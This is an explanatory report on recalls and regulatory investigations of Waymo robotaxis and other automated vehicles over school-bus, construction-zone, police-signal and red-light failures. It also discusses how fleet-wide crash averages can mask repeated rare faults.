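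Five days after the flooding, Waymo and Lurie announced that the company would pause rides across the Bay Area before another storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing early gives the cars time to park before the streets clog. This works for a forecast storm, but not for a substation fire or an earthquake, which come without warning.

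## Recalls and investigations of deployed vehicles

A manufacturer in the United States that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and provide a remedy. This is a safety recall, even if the company owns every affected vehicle and the remedy is a software update. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative. NHTSA's files cover faults on public roads, including some that earlier tests missed. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed four recalls that involved school buses, closed roads or police officers directing traffic.

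### A stop sign that travels

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out an arm with a stop sign. Other drivers usually have to stop until the lights go off and the arm folds away. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) counts these signs and lights as traffic control devices, like those at the roadside. They travel with the bus, so a prior map can't show where a car will encounter them.

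NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 after a news report about a driverless Waymo in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached a stopped bus from a side street on 22 September. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway and the car could not see the flashing lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. By that account, the car failed at the first step, which is finding the sign.

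Waymo gave a different cause for the wider problem in the recall it filed on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 of the company's fifth-generation driving systems. The software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

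These features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. Waymo traced the behaviour to a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' actions, and the new predictions sometimes caused it to treat a waiting car as an obstruction.

In these cases, the software detected the stop arm or the lights and began to obey them. It then applied the traffic rule incorrectly by giving another goal priority over remaining stopped. Testing sign recognition on recorded images would not have revealed this fault. A simulated drive could have, but only if it continued after the car first stopped.

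Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while studying a rise in cars passing buses. Between 5 and 17 November they installed an update that stops the car from putting the priority vehicle's progress ahead of the duty to wait. The company decided on 2 December to issue a recall, by which time every affected car had the new software. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

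### Violations after the update

Lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, in a letter dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one case, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the streets during the hours when school buses run. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

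Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. However, the company was still installing the remedy until 17 November, so some of the cars may have been running the old software. This weakens the five violations as evidence against the remedy.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still extended. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order a recall, published these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

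Here the car had stopped correctly, but a person misread the signals. The recall notice described a different fault, in how the car prioritized its goals, so the remedy did not address this error. Remote checks can therefore introduce errors as well as delays like those they caused during San Francisco's power cut.

The Waymo and five vehicles driven by people passed the stopped bus that morning. The Waymo had been the first to stop.

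The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the update.

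If those incidents are violations of the same kind, the update did not end the problem. But the rate could still have fallen even though most of the incidents came after the update, because the later period is much longer. Suppose NHTSA had found 20 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025 and 25 in the 36 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.7. The fleet also grew, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

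The public can't do this calculation with the real numbers because the agency's file marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

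### Ramp closures and cones

Google based its 2014 claim about unmapped stop signs on a feature for construction sites, but a Waymo recall in June 2026 shows how limited that claim is. The company recalled 3,871 driving systems because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones in one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between closure cones into lanes under construction on 18 May.

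The Phoenix cars failed to read a temporary sign. A closure sign is harder than a stop sign in some respects, because its meaning may depend on its wording and it applies only to traffic entering the ramp. The incidents show that modern robotaxis don't always follow new signs, but they don't disprove Google's old claim about stop signs.

The Phoenix closures also weaken Urmson's argument that Google would have time to add new signals to the map. The closures were planned in advance, but either the information did not reach the cars or the cars did not act on it. Waymo's remedy included new software and changes to its operations to better identify planned construction zones.

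The notice attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a fault in applying a rule, and the second is a fault in perceiving the road. The notice doesn't state how many of the seven cars had each fault, so an outsider can't tell which was more common.

Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. Alerts shared between cars don't help if the first car doesn't detect a problem.

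Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and raised the priority of avoiding them. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which is a sensible precaution because it doesn't require a definite detection.

The incidents resumed in the autumn, when Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had released an update on 6 November to reduce entries into closed lanes, according to AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026). The last three incidents may mean that this update also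 fell short, although some cars may not yet have received it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide on 18 November and recalled its fleet of 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation systems two days later. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven incidents.

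For now, the remedy is to remove freeways from the cars' operational design domain. This should prevent the incidents far more reliably than another update, but it doesn't make the cars any better at recognizing closures, and crews also close lanes on city streets.

### Officers and rolling roadblocks

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for the same number of systems. It concerns manual traffic control, in which a person directs traffic by hand. A car that had stopped for a police officer's hand signal might then enter the junction without permission. The recall applies to software released before 17 September 2026, according to *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 界面. Waymo therefore seems to have had a fix about two months before it filed the recall.

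In 2014, Google's car could not have spotted an officer waving from the roadside. Waymo's cars can now recognise such a signal and respond to it, but they fail to keep obeying it.

Several faults could cause this. The software might stop detecting the officer behind a lorry and treat the order as ended. It might misread a wave to another driver as permission to go. Or it might store the order but give a green light priority over it. Each fault would need a different repair, and a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would miss all of them.

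In the school-bus cases, the cars also stopped and then set off too early. A driver at an ordinary stop sign decides when the way is clear, but a driver stopped for a school bus or an officer has to wait until someone else ends the stop. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's schools, said that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. A car that does this has recognised the bus's stop sign but applied the wrong rule for when to leave.

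California's police also control traffic without any fixed sign or signal. In a rolling roadblock, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across lanes to hold back traffic behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan describes a Waymo that tried to drive past one in November 2026. The car briefly moved onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

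Hogan argues that most human drivers would hang back even if they had never seen a rolling roadblock, because they would understand what the officer wanted. A rule for rolling roadblocks would fix this case, but police can improvise other ways of stopping traffic. He expects developers to correct the cars "recall by recall" as these situations arise. That may work, but the first car to meet each new situation will not have the correction.

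### Red lights

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, steers and brakes while a person supervises. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Tesla cars, partly because some had run red lights with the system on. The agency had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stay stopped at a red light, did not stop fully or showed the wrong colour on the driver's screen. Tesla had also reported six crashes, four with injuries, after cars entered junctions on red.

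The screen can help identify which step failed. If it showed green for a red light, the software had misread the lamp or chosen the wrong one. If it showed red and the car still moved off, the fault came later, perhaps in matching the light to the lane or in planning the car's movement. The complaints included both behaviours, so a single cause probably doesn't explain them all.

Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with state authorities to find out whether the failure was repeatable there, and reported that Tesla had since taken action at the intersection. Repeated failures in one place suggest a problem with the layout or position of the signals, since random misreadings would be spread more widely. If Tesla corrected only that intersection, its cars could still fail at similar ones elsewhere.

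NHTSA opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, which it can close or move to an engineering analysis that may lead to a recall. In December 2025 the agency was still gathering evidence, and its count of alleged violations had risen to about 80. A person was meant to supervise each car, so the incidents also involve drivers who did not brake in time. They aren't directly comparable with a driverless fleet's record.

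An older case is closer to the failure Urmson described. On 14 December 2016, the first day of Uber's self-driving service in San Francisco, one of its cars ran a red light in front of a pedestrian crossing. Uber blamed the person behind the wheel. Two months later, The New York Times reported, citing two employees and internal documents, that the car had been driving itself. According to the documents, the mapping programs in Uber's cars had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the San Francisco area.

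The Uber episode suggests that a signal missing from the system's records was already a practical danger in 2016. It isn't evidence about current cars, because Uber's software has long been out of use. California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 test cars soon after the episode because the company had no permit for autonomous testing.

In autumn 2026, a small pavement delivery robot made by Starship crossed a street in Tallinn against a pedestrian signal, and nine bus passengers were hurt. Starship blamed bright billboards and lights nearby.

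If that explanation is right, the robot failed to find the pedestrian signal or to read its colour against a confusing background. Glare and coloured lights are familiar problems, and a slow robot can easily deal with them by waiting at the kerb until it has a clear view or by asking a person for help. Either would do little harm beyond delaying the delivery. The billboards may have caused the poor reading, but they don't explain why the robot relied on it to cross.

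### Missing miles and missing reports

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. With that figure, the agency could calculate a failure rate per encounter, which it can't do from a count of violations alone. Waymo's answer isn't public.

Austin's records allow a rough comparison with human drivers. The school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News. That is about 194 a week over 36 school weeks, and Waymo's 1.5 a week would be about 0.8% of them.

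How this record compares with the average driver's depends on Waymo's share of the traffic around stopped buses. If the share is 0.8%, Waymo cars are about as bad as the average driver, and if it is 0.08%, they are about ten times worse. Koopman estimates that their record may be ten times worse, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated cars were better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman's estimate also covers the weeks before the update. Neither Waymo nor Koopman has published enough data for an outsider to check their claims.

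Which cases reach regulators also depends on whether someone sees or records them. Koopman points out that most of the school-bus reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on chance witnesses. A city without cameras could have the same problem and no record of it. NHTSA had one media report when it opened its investigation, but it judged that there had probably been other such incidents because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

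Crashes are better documented because companies have to report many of them to NHTSA. A crash report prompted the agency to open another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo struck a child near a school in California, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may not trigger a report.

Publicity can also make a problem seem to be growing. After the first videos from Atlanta and Austin, parents, bus drivers and journalists had more reason to watch for Waymo cars and report them. This might explain part of the rise after the update, although it would matter less in Austin, where the cameras were already recording.

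Manufacturers write the recall notices, including the descriptions of the cause. They have the best data, since only they can examine what the software detected and why it moved the car. But they also have an interest in describing a fault as narrow and already fixed. In the December notice, the manufacturer attributed the school-bus problem to one conflict between aims, whereas the NTSB's account of the January incident focused on a remote worker's wrong answer. Uber's first account of its red-light violation also differed from its internal documents.

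The absence of collisions is only somewhat reassuring, since twenty illegal passes without a collision would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to about 14% per pass. The true risk is surely much lower, because Waymo's cars were still detecting and avoiding pedestrians.

### How a low crash rate can hide a repeated failure

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. The company calculates this figure itself, and the result depends on its estimate of how often human drivers would crash on similar roads. It is still stronger evidence than the violation counts, because it covers a large distance and outsiders can check many of the crashes against the reports companies must file.

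The figure is consistent with the recalls because it is an average over all miles, and very few of those miles involve stopped school buses. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a fleet drives 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have 20 serious crashes. The fleet has one serious crash away from school buses. It also encounters 20,000 stopped school buses, and one in 1,000 illegal passes leads to a serious crash.

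| Share of buses passed illegally | Illegal passes | Expected serious crashes at buses | Expected serious crashes in all | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 95% fewer |
| 2% | 400 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 93% fewer |
| 20% | 4,000 | 4 | 5 | 75% fewer |

With 400 illegal passes of school buses, the fleet would still have 93% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It would look much safer overall even if it ignored one school bus in five. The crash rate alone would give no reason to suspect a fault at school buses, though a bus driver in a city with many robotaxis might see an illegal pass every week.

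Crash rates also leave out violations that cause no harm because a child waits, an officer steps back or a construction crew is working further along the road. Other people may have prevented a crash in those cases, but they may be less able to do so if the same fault occurs on a faster road or in worse light.

A past average can also come from older software than the version now on the road. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but the release that caused the school-bus fault is dated 20 August, so none of those miles could have revealed it. Koopman makes the general point that if an update introduces a new failure, the earlier miles are no longer good evidence for that behaviour. A company would have to repeat its tests at school buses after each update that might affect how its vehicles behave around them, including updates to software unrelated to reading signs.

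A reader of Koopman's article objected that a fleet with much better overall safety might be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. That is a reasonable argument for someone choosing between a robotaxi and an average human driver, and a citywide ban over school buses could cause more deaths than it prevented. But regulators can reduce the risk from a known fault without banning the cars entirely, through narrower measures such as California's freeway ban or the limited hours that Austin's school district requested.

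The average also combines benefits and risks that fall on different people. Passengers and other motorists gain from fewer ordinary crashes, while children at bus stops and crews at roadworks bear more of the risk from these faults. That risk grows with the fleet. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, compared with the 4,488 systems in the November recalls. If its cars kept encountering closures and school buses at the same rate and failing at the same share of them, there would be about four and a half times as many incidents, with no change in the crash rate per mile.
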